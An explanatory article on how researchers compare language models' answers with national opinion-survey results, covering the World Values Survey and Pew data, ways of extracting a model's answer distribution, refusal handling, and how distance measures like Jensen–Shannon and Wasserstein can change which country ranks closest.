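# Scoring how closely language models match national survey answers

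## From survey answers to a list of most similar countries

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a piece of writing. ChatGPT and Claude both run on such models, which will usually answer opinion questions. Since 2023, researchers have systematically given models the questions from international opinion surveys and compared the models' answers with the answers people gave in each country. The comparison produces one number per country, and researchers sort these numbers into a list with the country whose answers are closest to the model's at the top.

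The country score grew out of work on the United States. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models with 60 US demographic groups. In June of the same year, a team at the AI company Anthropic that included Durmus replaced the groups with countries and introduced the country score in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). The team worried that a model that over-represents the views of some populations might spread those views and make people's opinions more alike.

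### What the surveys supply

Two long-running survey programmes supply the human answers. The World Values Survey (WVS) began in 1981. Its national teams give representative samples a standard questionnaire on subjects from religion and family to democracy and immigration. Its seventh wave is the usual reference and covers 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories, according to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, a catalogue page from a German social-science archive. The other is the Global Attitudes series of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. According to Pew Research Center's *International Surveys*, a national sample usually includes at least 1,000 interviews with adults, and the pollsters weight the answers so that the mix of gender, age and education matches official statistics.

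Researchers who score models mostly use national aggregates rather than individual interviews. For each question, the *country distribution* gives the share of a country's respondents who chose each answer option. If 300 of 1,000 respondents agree strongly with a statement, the country distribution has 0.30 on "agree strongly". It doesn't record who gave which answer, so a country where the young disagree with the old can have the same distribution as one where age makes no difference.

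A country's survey result is also an estimate from a particular time. With 1,000 interviews, a share near one half has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, even if the sampling is perfect. Fieldwork dates can also differ by years within one wave. In wave 7, according to the GESIS fieldwork table, Americans answered by web and telephone in spring 2017, Japanese by post in September 2019, and Indians face to face in June and July 2023. Scoring a 2026 model against wave 7 therefore compares it with Americans from nine years earlier. An eighth wave began in January 2024 and is planned for 2024–2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)*.

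The examples below use three invented countries where everyone has answered the same question, with four options from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". In Country X, the answers are spread almost evenly over the options. In Country Y, most people agree strongly. In Country Z, 45% agree strongly, 45% disagree strongly, and the other 10% chose the two middle options.

What separates X from Y is partly how concentrated the answers are, and *entropy* puts a number on that. Multiply each share by its own logarithm, add up the products and reverse the sign:

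$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

An option that nobody chose adds nothing to the entropy. Dividing the entropy by the logarithm of the number of options gives *normalised entropy*, which is 0 when everyone picks the same option and 1 when every option gets an equal share (a *uniform* distribution).

| | Agree strongly | Agree | Disagree | Disagree strongly | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
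| Country X | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Country Y | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| Country Z | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Entropy does not depend on which options are popular. If everybody in Country Y switched to the opposite view, its entropy would still be 0.62.

### What the model supplies

A person answering a survey ticks one box, but a language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text at each step. Durmus and colleagues ended their prompt mid-sentence, just before the letter of an answer. The probabilities of the letters A, B, C and so on then form a distribution over the options, called the *model distribution*. There are other ways to get one, such as asking the model to state percentages.

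The people a model's answers most resemble can depend on which stage of its training researchers test. Developers first train a *base model* only to predict text, then turn it into an assistant through *post-training*, which is further training on instructions and preferences. Santurkar and colleagues found that base models came closest to Americans with low incomes and moderate to conservative views, whereas models trained on human feedback came closest to liberal Americans with high incomes.

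### The 2023 score

The human answers come from GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of 2,556 multiple-choice questions assembled by Durmus and colleagues. Of these, 2,203 come from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from wave 7 of the WVS. One question asks whether men make better business executives than women, and another asks whether employers should put citizens before immigrants when jobs are scarce. Many questions include "don't know" as an option. Each row pairs a question with the response percentages for every country that has data, according to Anthropic's *Dataset Card for GlobalOpinionQA* (2023). The dataset covers 138 countries, according to *Group Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper on fitting models to the preferences of groups.

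The comparison used a single model, an Anthropic assistant post-trained with human feedback and a written list of principles.

The calculation itself is short. For each question, the team recorded the probability the model gave to each option. For each country with respondents on that question, they divided the number who chose an option by the number who answered. They then measured how far apart the two distributions lay, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they diverge. One minus that distance is the similarity on the question, and the country's score is the plain average of the similarities over all questions. In symbols:

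$$S_{mc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n}\Big[\,1 - d\big(P_m(q),\,P_c(q)\big)\Big]$$

Here $P_m(q)$ is the model distribution for question $q$, $P_c(q)$ is the country distribution, $d$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance and $n$ is the number of questions. Sorting the countries by $S_{mc}$ gives the list of most similar countries.

The procedure does not depend on this particular distance, as Durmus and colleagues point out. *Group Preference Optimization* keeps it on the grounds that the answer options in the dataset generally have no order. That is partly because of how the dataset stores them. Options running from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly" form a scale. So does a rating from 0 to 10 of how much a wealthy family helps a person get ahead, but the prompt for that question listed "very important", the top of the scale, between 1 and 2.

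The plain average, also a choice, gives every question the same weight, and 86% of the questions come from Pew. When Durmus and colleagues had the model sort the questions by topic, most fell under "politics and policy" or "regions and countries". So a high score for a country that took part in both Pew and the WVS mostly reflects similar answers to Pew's questions on politics and international matters. The score for a country that took part only in the WVS rests on at most 353 questions.

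### Three ways of asking

Durmus and colleagues ran the comparison under three conditions. In the first, they gave the model the survey question as written, with no country named in the instructions. Its answers were most similar to those of the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The researchers thought this was probably because the training text was mostly English and the human feedback came mostly from North Americans. But when they varied the amount of feedback training, they were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled, which fits badly with the feedback part of that explanation.

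Some questions make little sense without a named country. One is about how satisfied the respondent is with the way democracy is working "in our country". The model's answer was "somewhat satisfied", followed by a statement that, as an AI assistant, it had no opinion on how well democracy was working. It is unclear what such an answer measures, but the average gives it the same weight as any other.

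In the second condition, the prompt began with a phrase such as "How would someone from Russia answer the following question". The team tried this with six countries, and the model's answers now tended to be closest to those of the country in the prompt. But this average improvement can hide some strange answers. One question asks whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of Russians chose "morally unacceptable", as did about 31% of Americans. The model gave that option 0.8% when asked plainly and 73.9% when asked to answer as a Russian would. The Russian prompt therefore made the error larger, from 30 points too low to 43 points too high. Durmus and colleagues saw such answers as possible stereotypes and warned against taking the higher similarity score as evidence that the model understood the country.

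The third condition used questions that the model had translated into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, without naming a country. Its answers in Russian were still closer to those of the United States, Canada and some European countries than to those of Russia. Poor translation is an unlikely reason, since native speakers who checked 100 translated questions gave average marks between 4.62 and 4.88 out of 5. Naming a country in English and translating the question could produce opposite answers. For example, 57% of Turkish respondents said the government should be able to stop people from publicly calling for violent protests. The model's answer matched theirs when it was asked in English what someone from Turkey would answer, but favored free speech when the question was in Turkish.

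Durmus and colleagues cautioned that survey researchers wrote these questions for people, and that it is uncertain whether a model's answers measure the same thing. They also noted that on some questions the model put nearly all its probability on one option, while people in every country were divided. They shuffled the order of the options to check whether it affected the results, and their main conclusions stayed largely the same.

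They also conceded that a national average hides disagreements within a country. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) gives some idea of how much that matters. It scores newer models against the European Social Survey and reports a gap of 0.09 between the best-matched country, Sweden, and the worst-matched, Bulgaria. That is larger than the gap between groups for any single social characteristic in the study. So in Europe at least, country is a reasonable way to group people, though far from the only one.

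### What later studies kept and changed

The 2023 model is outdated, but researchers still use the study's design. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, put 55 WVS items to a later Claude model, both as direct questions and as requests for advice. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests the named-country condition again on GPT-5.4 and three other recent models, using 101 WVS questions. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, used 50 questions from the GlobalOpinionQA dataset for a different purpose, to test whether models change their positions when they argue with one another.

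*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) repeated the 2023 comparison more fully. It tested eight models, including GPT-5, against the 66 countries and territories in WVS wave 7, using the 144 questions left after excluding those that call for personal experience or have a factual answer. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, the closest countries included the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) but not China, and the furthest included Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). The closest countries were much like those in the 2023 list.

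Liu and colleagues found an effect of translation that the 2023 paper did not. When the prompt named no country, switching it from English to Chinese raised the average similarity to China across the eight models from 0.812 to 0.837. Naming China in an English prompt raised it about as much, to 0.836. It is hard to say why the two papers differ, because Liu and colleagues changed several things at once. They used newer models, took the translated questions from the official WVS questionnaires, asked the models to state percentages, and used a distance that takes the order of the options into account. These changes also mean that their score of 0.897 for the United States isn't comparable with scores from the 2023 paper.

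First place on the list can mean little by itself, as the invented countries show. Suppose Model M answers the question in the table with 0.30 on "agree strongly", 0.60 on "agree", 0.10 on "disagree" and 0 on "disagree strongly". On this one question, using logarithms to base 2, the 2023 score is 0.61 for Country Y, 0.58 for Country X and 0.34 for Country Z. Country Y comes first even though 70% of its people agree strongly and the model gives that option 30%, which is exactly the option's share in Country X. Country Y leads Country X by only 0.03, and there is no score yet for a model with no opinion, which would spread its answers evenly, to compare these with.

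## How a response distribution is obtained from a model

A country's distribution comes from counting people's answers. A language model has no population to count, so researchers construct its distribution, usually in one of four ways. Model M's shares of (0.30, 0.60, 0.10, 0) could be the probabilities of four answer letters, a tally of repeated answers, or percentages the model wrote when asked. The score can be computed from any of these, but they mean different things.

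### Four routes

The 2023 country comparison used the probabilities of the option letters, as did *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* before it. The letters need not get all of the probability, because the model spreads it over every possible next *token* (the word or piece of a word that it produces in one step). Suppose the four letters get 0.24, 0.48, 0.08 and 0. The remaining 0.20 goes to tokens that aren't options, such as "As", which often begins a refusal. Dividing the letters' probabilities by their sum, 0.80, gives Model M's distribution. Programs usually report the logarithm of each probability, written $\ell_i$ for option $i$, so the calculation is

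$$P_m(i) = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

Researchers can also run the same prompt many times and count the answers. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) defines an option's share as the number of runs that chose it divided by the number of runs that gave a valid answer. Each run draws its answer at random, and the *temperature* setting controls how much the draw favours the most likely options. The program raises every probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. If the model replies with only a letter and the temperature is 1, the shares approach the letter probabilities as the number of runs grows. At a temperature of 0.7, Model M's shares would instead approach (0.26, 0.69, 0.05, 0).

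The number of runs also affects the estimated distribution. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) describes a version with five runs at a temperature of 0.7, which can only produce shares in steps of 0.2. With Model M, about three quarters of five-run tallies would contain no "disagree" answers.

The method that takes the least computation is to use a single answer. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely option, which is called *greedy decoding*, and Model M's distribution becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) ran most of their experiments in *Randomness, Not Representation* at this setting. A majority vote over several runs or prompts also assigns all the probability to one option.

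Finally, the researcher can ask the model to write down percentages for all the options. Liu and colleagues did this in their 2025 study of the WVS, partly because it doesn't require access to token probabilities. The wording of the request affects what the percentages measure. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) tells the model to rely on "your understanding of how humans may respond", even when the prompt names no country. If the resulting percentages resemble Canada's, this shows that the model's estimate of how people answer is similar to how Canadians answer, not that the model agrees with Canadians.

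| Route | What a share of 0.60 means | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | Among the option letters, this one has 60% of the probability | Only if the company reports token probabilities |
| Repeated sampling | 60% of the valid runs gave this answer | Yes |
| One answer | Cannot occur, since every share is 0 or 1 | Yes |
| Stated percentages | The model wrote that 60% of people would choose this | Yes |

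Only the percentages that a model states refer to people, as the shares in a country's distribution do. The probabilities of answer letters and the tallies of repeated answers show how likely one model is to give each answer. A model that varies between two answers can therefore have the same numbers as a country split between two firmly held views.

The last column of the table matters because many models are available only through their developers' interfaces, which control what outsiders can see. In early 2023, OpenAI's interface returned the 100 most likely tokens and AI21's returned 10. If an answer letter was missing from the list, Santurkar and colleagues gave it an upper bound no higher than the lowest probability on the list. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) could use only the top five tokens for OpenAI's models. The limit was later 20 for GPT-3.5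 and GPT-4, according to *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025), which used repeated sampling instead for GPT-5.

For models that write out their reasoning before answering, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, read the probabilities at the first token after the reasoning. By then the model has often reached an answer, so the probabilities reflect only that line of reasoning, which might differ in another run.

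### One model, two shapes

The 2023 paper contains an example of how much the routes can differ on a single question. On the question about sex between unmarried adults, with no country named, the model gave 67.3% of its probability to "depends on the situation" and the rest to the other options. In its generated text, the model also chose "depends on the situation", then added that, as an AI system, it makes no moral judgments on such issues. A researcher who recorded the letter probabilities would get a fairly spread-out distribution, while one who recorded the option chosen in the text would assign 100% to that option. The *total variation distance* between the two distributions is 0.33. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between them, or the share of answers that would have to change to turn one into the other.

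Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested three ways of obtaining a distribution on a question with a known answer. They told models how biased a coin was and asked them to simulate a flip. The probabilities models assigned to "H" and "T" were far from the bias given in the prompt. Models came much closer when they stated the percentages or wrote out a sequence of 30 flips.

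Meister and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer survey questions as particular groups of people. Its average total variation distance from the real answers was 0.550 when the distribution was taken from the probabilities it gave each answer letter, and 0.229 when it stated percentages. Giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.363, so GPT-4 did worse than this baseline with the first method and considerably better with the second. Flattening the letter probabilities with a higher temperature reduced the distance to 0.273, which suggests that most of the error came from putting too much probability on too few options rather than from favouring the wrong ones.

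*Speak vs. Know* has the most direct comparison of the two routes on WVS questions. The table shows the normalised entropy from each route for three models when no country was named, and how often both routes gave the same top answer.

| | Letter probabilities | Stated percentages | Same top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.17 | 0.85 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.51 | 0.83 | 61% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.42 | 0.87 | 56% |

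The 66 countries and territories averaged 0.77 and ranged from 0.66 to 0.89. All three models were more concentrated than the most concentrated country when measured by letter probabilities, but flatter than the average country when measured by stated percentages. The last column shows that on roughly four questions in ten, the option with the highest stated percentage was not the one with the highest letter probability. This is perhaps more worrying, since a difference in top answers can't be explained by one route being flatter than the other.

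Researchers tend to prefer stated percentages because they come closer to human answers. Ahnert and colleagues found the same in a much larger experiment, with 32 million simulated answers from ten models. They gave each model descriptions of real American and German survey respondents, collected answers in eight ways, and averaged the answers by group. Stated percentages matched the groups' distributions well in all four surveys, and letter probabilities often did worse.

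A closer match to people's answers is a good reason to use stated percentages when predicting a named group's answers, because the prediction can be right or wrong. It is a weaker reason when the prompt names no group and the researcher wants to know whom the model resembles. If researchers choose a method because it makes models look more like people, some of the similarity they report comes from that choice.

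In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of the two distributions. They set the weight to keep the letter route's top answer on top wherever possible while staying close to the stated percentages. Across six models and three datasets, agreement with the letter route's top answer rose from 71.6% to 95.6%, but distance from the human answers also rose, from 28.8% to 33.8%. It is hard to say what a share in this mixture represents, because it averages the model's probability of giving an answer with its estimate of how many people would give it.

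### Refusals and "don't know"

Both people and models sometimes decline to answer survey questions. The 2023 prompts listed "Don't know" or "DK/Refused" as an option where the survey data included it, so the model could choose it. Other researchers drop non-answers. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026), for example, removes WVS respondents with missing values before comparing them with models.

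The letter route drops the model's refusals automatically, because the division removes any probability on other tokens, which was 20% in the example above. Repeated sampling leaves invalid runs out of the count. When a model asked to state percentages gave an unusable reply, which was rare, Liu and colleagues reran the prompt at higher and higher temperatures until they got a valid distribution.

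Dropping refusals can make two very different sets of answers look identical. Suppose that in a country of 1,000 respondents, 480 agree, 320 disagree and 200 don't know. A model declines to answer in 90 of 100 runs, agrees in six and disagrees in four. Without the non-answers, both distributions are 60% agree and 40% disagree. If "don't know" and refusals are counted together as a third option, the total variation distance between the distributions is 0.70.

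Leaving out whole questions also has a drawback, because refusals cluster on particular subjects. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* reports that European Social Survey respondents most often declined to place themselves on a left–right scale (14.9%) or to say how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work (13.2%). At least one model refused each of these questions completely, and the paper's main analysis left both out.

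In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) put ten survey questions to 12 models to place them on the Inglehart–Welzel map, a two-dimensional chart of countries' values. Llama-3.1-8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 wordings, and AceGPT-7B, a model trained for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride. A position on the map requires all ten answers, so neither model has one. The refused questions are also among those that separate countries most sharply, so the refusals remove some of the most informative items.

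Rewording a question to avoid a refusal can make the question less reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT-7B had refused the survey's own wording, "How important is God". The paraphrase was the least reliable of the ten questions. When they restored the original wording, the question moved to sixth.

### How much depends on the instrument

Khan and colleagues tested three assumptions behind such comparisons. *Stability* means the result doesn't change when the format changes but the meaning stays the same. *Extrapolability* means a model's resemblance to a culture on a few issues predicts its resemblance on others. *Steerability* means a prompt can reliably make a model answer from a particular culture's perspective. They used five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, and averaged three runs of each query.

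One test of the stability of models' answers used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA with four-point scales and answers from 15 countries. It changed only the direction of the scale, or whether the model had to reply with an option's number or its wording. With all answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average shift was often larger than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114. Reversing a scale could therefore move a model's answers further than a typical country lies from the international average.

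In a second stability test, the models judged pairs of job applicants' cover letters that expressed opposite cultural values. Requiring a model to give reasons before its rating had an effect size of 0.770 when the letters differed in long-term or short-term orientation, but only 0.015, indistinguishable from no effect, when they differed in attitudes to hierarchy.

The extrapolability result is less specific to models. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by six cultural dimensions and checked how well fewer dimensions reproduced the grouping. With only one or two dimensions, the agreement was close to chance for both the human data and the models' answers, which is an argument against using short questionnaires with either people or models.

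In the steerability test, the models were asked to answer as people from each of the 15 countries. The average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. With a prompt that software had optimised on half of the questions, the ratio fell to 1.94. Even then, another country's answers were on average closer to a country's own than the model's were. Some of this gap may come from how the answers were obtained. GlobalOpinionQA contains only national aggregates, and averages over a thousand people tend to lie closer together than single answers at a temperature of 0.

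The clearest evidence that leaving out an answer option can change the result comes from an experiment by Khan and colleagues. Other researchers had reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues got a similar ranking of 11 countries when they used a four-point scale that forced a preference. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it in 100% of the comparisons and the ranking disappeared. However, they write that their work does not show such evaluations to be "fundamentally invalid".

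Nguyen and Ahmad put a number on the noise. For each model and question, they measured how much the answers varied over ten repeated runs of one prompt ($\sigma_{\text{seed}}$) and over 30 versions of the prompt ($\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$). The versions combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being". They then divided by the spread of the 12 models' average answers to the question:

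$$\text{noise-to-signal ratio} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{models}}}$$

Refusals left three of the 120 model–question pairs without a ratio. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the other 117, meaning that the noise was larger than the differences between models. The median ratio was 0.87 and the highest was 5.56. Larger models did not always give steadier answers, as GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions and the smaller GPT-4o-mini's on two.

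These ratios are easy to over-read because they don't take countries' answers into account. The denominator, which Nguyen and Ahmad call the cultural signal, is the spread between models. Suppose the models' average answers all lie between 8.5 and 9 on a ten-point scale, while countries range from 2 to 8. Half a point of noise would give a ratio well above 1, but it would still be clear which end of the range the models were nearest. Nguyen and Ahmad also acknowledge that adding the two kinds of noise gives a higher figure than the usual way of combining independent errors. On the other hand, Claude Sonnet 4.6's noise between runs was zero by construction, so its ratios are probably too low.

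The shifts on the map are more relevant to rankings of countries. Changing only the prompt's tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 map units, which is comparable to the gaps between countries. The largest shift for Qwen2.5-3B was 0.11. With the neutral tone, all ten models with a position on the map were in the half where people value self-expression more than survival, as earlier studies had found. So the broad result seems robust, but a claim that a model is closer to one country than to its neighbour could easily depend on the prompt's tone.

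### Whether better prompts or more samples help

Repeating a prompt gives a more precise estimate of how one model responds to that prompt, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to another reasonable prompt. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, repeatedly asked nine models for percentages over airports, restaurants and products. The most popular options stabilized within 20 repetitions. But they differed between Llama models of different sizes, and the differences between these models were larger than those caused by changing the prompt. The study covered consumer choices rather than values, but the same limit on repetition applies to both.

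Researchers can also average a model's answers over several prompts. *The Generation Gap* (2024) put WVS questions to models in eight wordings and got inconsistent answers on 56.3% of the questions. It uses the average because, on 95.5% of the questions, more than half of the answers fell on one option or those next to it. Averaging works well if the wordings scatter answers around a stable centre, but less well if they push answers in one direction. In Nguyen and Ahmad's data, the friendly and combative tones both tended to move models towards self-expression and secular values, so an average would depend on how many prompts of each tone the researcher included.

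Some changes to the method make a model's answers more consistent. Ahnert and colleagues reversed the order of the options and swapped letters for full text, then measured how well a model's answers agreed with each other on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For the larger models, answers taken from letter probabilities scored 0.27, partly because a model can favour an option for its label, such as "A". Making the model pick one option, with all other output blocked, raised the score to 0.74. Having models reason before answering did not consistently improve how well they matched the human groups.

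*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) provides the main evidence against the pessimistic view. Using 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, the study found that large models were reasonably consistent across paraphrases, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a question. The models were at least as consistent as the 165 human participants, but they were less consistent on controversial topics, such as euthanasia, than on uncontroversial ones.

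These findings conflict less than they seem to, because most of Moore and colleagues' questions had only two sides, support or oppose. A model that switched between "agree" and "agree strongly" would have counted as consistent. Khan and colleagues' four-point scales would have registered the difference, and so would the country score. The comparison with individual people also favors the models, because one respondent's inconsistency largely averages out in a national sample of a thousand, while a model's stays in the score unless the researcher varies the prompt.

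## The distance measures and how they disagree

Which country ranks closest to a model depends on how a researcher measures the distance between the model's answer distribution and each country's. Model M is closest to Country Y by the Jensen–Shannon distance, which the 2023 comparison used, but closest to Country X by total variation distance. Both calculations are correct, but the two measures weight differences between distributions differently.

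In the formulas below, $m_i$ is the share the model gives to option $i$, $c_i$ is the share of the country's respondents who chose it, and $N$ is the number of options.

### Total variation distance

Total variation is the simplest of the measures:

$$TV(m,c) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - c_i|$$

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute gaps between the model's and the country's shares for each option. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 when no option has a share from both the model and the country. Between Model M and Country X, the gaps on the four options are 0, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.20. Half their sum is 0.35, so 35% of Country X's respondents would have to change their answers for the country to match the model. The formula halves the sum because each person who switches lowers one share and raises another.

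*Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), which compares base models with post-trained ones, gives an equivalent definition of total variation distance as the largest difference in the probability of any event. An event is any set of options, so the distance is at least as large as the gap on any single option. For example, when Durmus and colleagues asked their model to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave "a strong economy" 1.35%, while 83.08% of Russians and 41.2% of Americans chose it. The total variation distance on that question is therefore at least about 0.82 for Russia and 0.40 for the United States.

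This measure weights every change of answer equally, so a respondent who moves from "agree strongly" to "agree" adds as much to the distance as one who moves from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly".

### Kullback–Leibler divergence

The Kullback–Leibler divergence comes from information theory and compares shares by their ratio:

$$KL(m\,\|\,c) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \log \frac{m_i}{c_i}$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, with logarithms to base 2, is the average number of extra bits needed to record one of the model's answers using a code designed for the country's answers. It is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit. Swapping the two distributions can change its value, which is why mathematicians call it a divergence and not a distance.

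If the model gives some probability to an option that nobody in a country chose, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. This can easily happen with a sample of 1,000 people and a rarely chosen point on a ten-point scale, and one such question among hundreds makes the country's whole average infinite. Putting the country first doesn't solve the problem, because Model M gives "disagree strongly" a probability of 0 and some people in all three countries chose it. All three divergences are then infinite, so the countries can't be ranked.

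Researchers often replace the zero with a small number, but the result then depends on the number they choose. With the country first, replacing Model M's 0 with 0.01 and rescaling gives a divergence of 0.89 for Country X and 0.56 for Country Y. Replacing it with 0.0001 gives 2.21 and 0.75, so the smaller number more than doubles the divergence for Country X.

Some studies have used this measure anyway. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), a study of the models that developers use to score answers during training, lists *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* as one of them.

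### Jensen–Shannon divergence and distance

The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing both distributions with their average, $a_i = (m_i + c_i)/2$:

$$JSD(m,c) = \tfrac{1}{2}KL(m\,\|\,a) + \tfrac{1}{2}KL(c\,\|\,a), \qquad d_{JS}(m,c) = \sqrt{JSD(m,c)}$$

The average of the two distributions is above zero wherever either one is, so the formula never divides by zero. Swapping the distributions doesn't change the result. The square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the Jensen–Shannon distance. With logarithms to base 2, both the divergence and the distance range from 0 to 1.

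The divergence and the distance are easy to confuse. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) reports one minus the divergence, but the 2023 country comparison it cites as a precedent reports one minus the distance. Model M's similarity to Country Y is 0.85 with the divergence but only 0.61 with the distance.

Taking the square root of the divergence can change the order of the countries when scores are averaged over several questions, though not on a single question. Suppose a model's divergence is 0.25 from one country on each of two questions, and 0.04 and 0.49 from a second country. The first country has the lower average divergence (0.25 against 0.265), but after taking square roots, the second has the lower average distance (0.45 against 0.50). The order changes because the square root makes one large disagreement count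 less relative to several moderate ones.

The base of the logarithm also affects the scores. Switching from base 2 to natural logarithms multiplies every divergence by 0.69, so the largest possible distance falls from 1 to 0.83 and two distributions with nothing in common still get a similarity of 0.17. The switch also raises Model M's similarity to Country Y from 0.61 to 0.68. Scores from studies that use different bases are therefore hard to compare, though rankings within one study stay the same because every distance shrinks by the same factor. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026), a paper on simulated survey populations, specifies base 2 so that the divergence stays between 0 and 1. Elle's list of maximum distances gives 1 for the Jensen–Shannon distance, which holds only for base 2.

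### Wasserstein distance

None of the measures so far uses the order of the options. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar and colleagues explain why this can mislead. Suppose a question has four options, ranging from "a great deal" to "not at all", and every person answers "a great deal". One model always answers "a fair amount" and another always answers "not at all". The total variation distance is 1 for both models, although the first model's answer is much closer to the people's.

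Santurkar and colleagues therefore chose the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. It is the least total movement along the scale that turns one distribution into the other. The calculation uses cumulative shares. $F_m(j)$ is the share of the model's answers that fall on option $j$ or an earlier one, and $F_c(j)$ is the same for the country. Dividing by $N-1$, the number of steps from one end of the scale to the other, keeps the result between 0 and 1:

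$$W(m,c) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=1}^{N-1} |F_m(j) - F_c(j)|$$

| Cumulative share up to | Agree strongly | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Country X | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Country Y | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The gaps between Model M and Country X are 0, 0.35 and 0.20. They add up to 0.55, and dividing by three gives a distance of 0.18. For Country Y, the gaps are 0.40, 0 and 0.03, which gives a distance of 0.14. In the "a great deal" example, the first model's distance from the people is 0.33 and the second's is 1.

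Santurkar and colleagues averaged one minus this distance over all questions and called the result *alignment*. For a model $m$ and a group of people $g$:

$$A_{mg} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n}\Big[1 - W\big(P_m(q), P_g(q)\big)\Big]$$

"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" puts its model scores in context by computing the same score between groups of people. Each of its 60 demographic groups was closer to the US public as a whole than any of the nine models was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

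Dividing by $N-1$ stops long scales from dominating the average. Without it, a ten-point question could contribute as much as 9 and a yes/no question at most 1. But after the division, a one-step disagreement counts as 0.33 on a four-point scale and 0.11 on a ten-point scale, so small disagreements on long scales barely affect the average.

The formula also assumes that the steps are all the same size, which is hard to justify for worded options. Moving from "agree" to "disagree" reverses a person's position, whereas moving from "agree strongly" to "agree" only softens it. *ChronoCulture* (2026), which tests whether models know how cultures change over time, gives a more general formula that allows unequal steps. Each option has a position $x_j$ on the scale:

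$$W(m,c) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N-1} |F_m(j) - F_c(j)|\,(x_{j+1} - x_j)}{x_N - x_1}$$

If the step from "agree" to "disagree" is twice as long as the others, Model M's distance from Country X rises to 0.23 and its distance from Country Y falls to 0.11. If instead the step from "agree strongly" to "agree" is more than 1.3 times as long as the others, Country X becomes the closest country to the model. Nobody knows the true lengths, so a lead as small as Country Y's depends partly on the lengths assumed.

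### Options that don't fit on a scale

Many ordered questions include an option that has no obvious place in the order. The 2023 prompt about men as business executives listed "don't know" after "strongly disagree". If a researcher numbers the options from 1 to 5 in that order, "don't know" counts as stronger disagreement than "strongly disagree". A country where many people have no opinion then seems to disagree with the statement.

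A survey can also list its options in an order that doesn't match their meanings. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), which presents a method for training one model on the preferences of many groups, gives the example of a question about Germany's influence in the EU. The options are "too much", "too little", "about the right amount" and "DK/Refused". If they are numbered in that order, "too much" is one step from its opposite, "too little", but two steps from "about the right amount".

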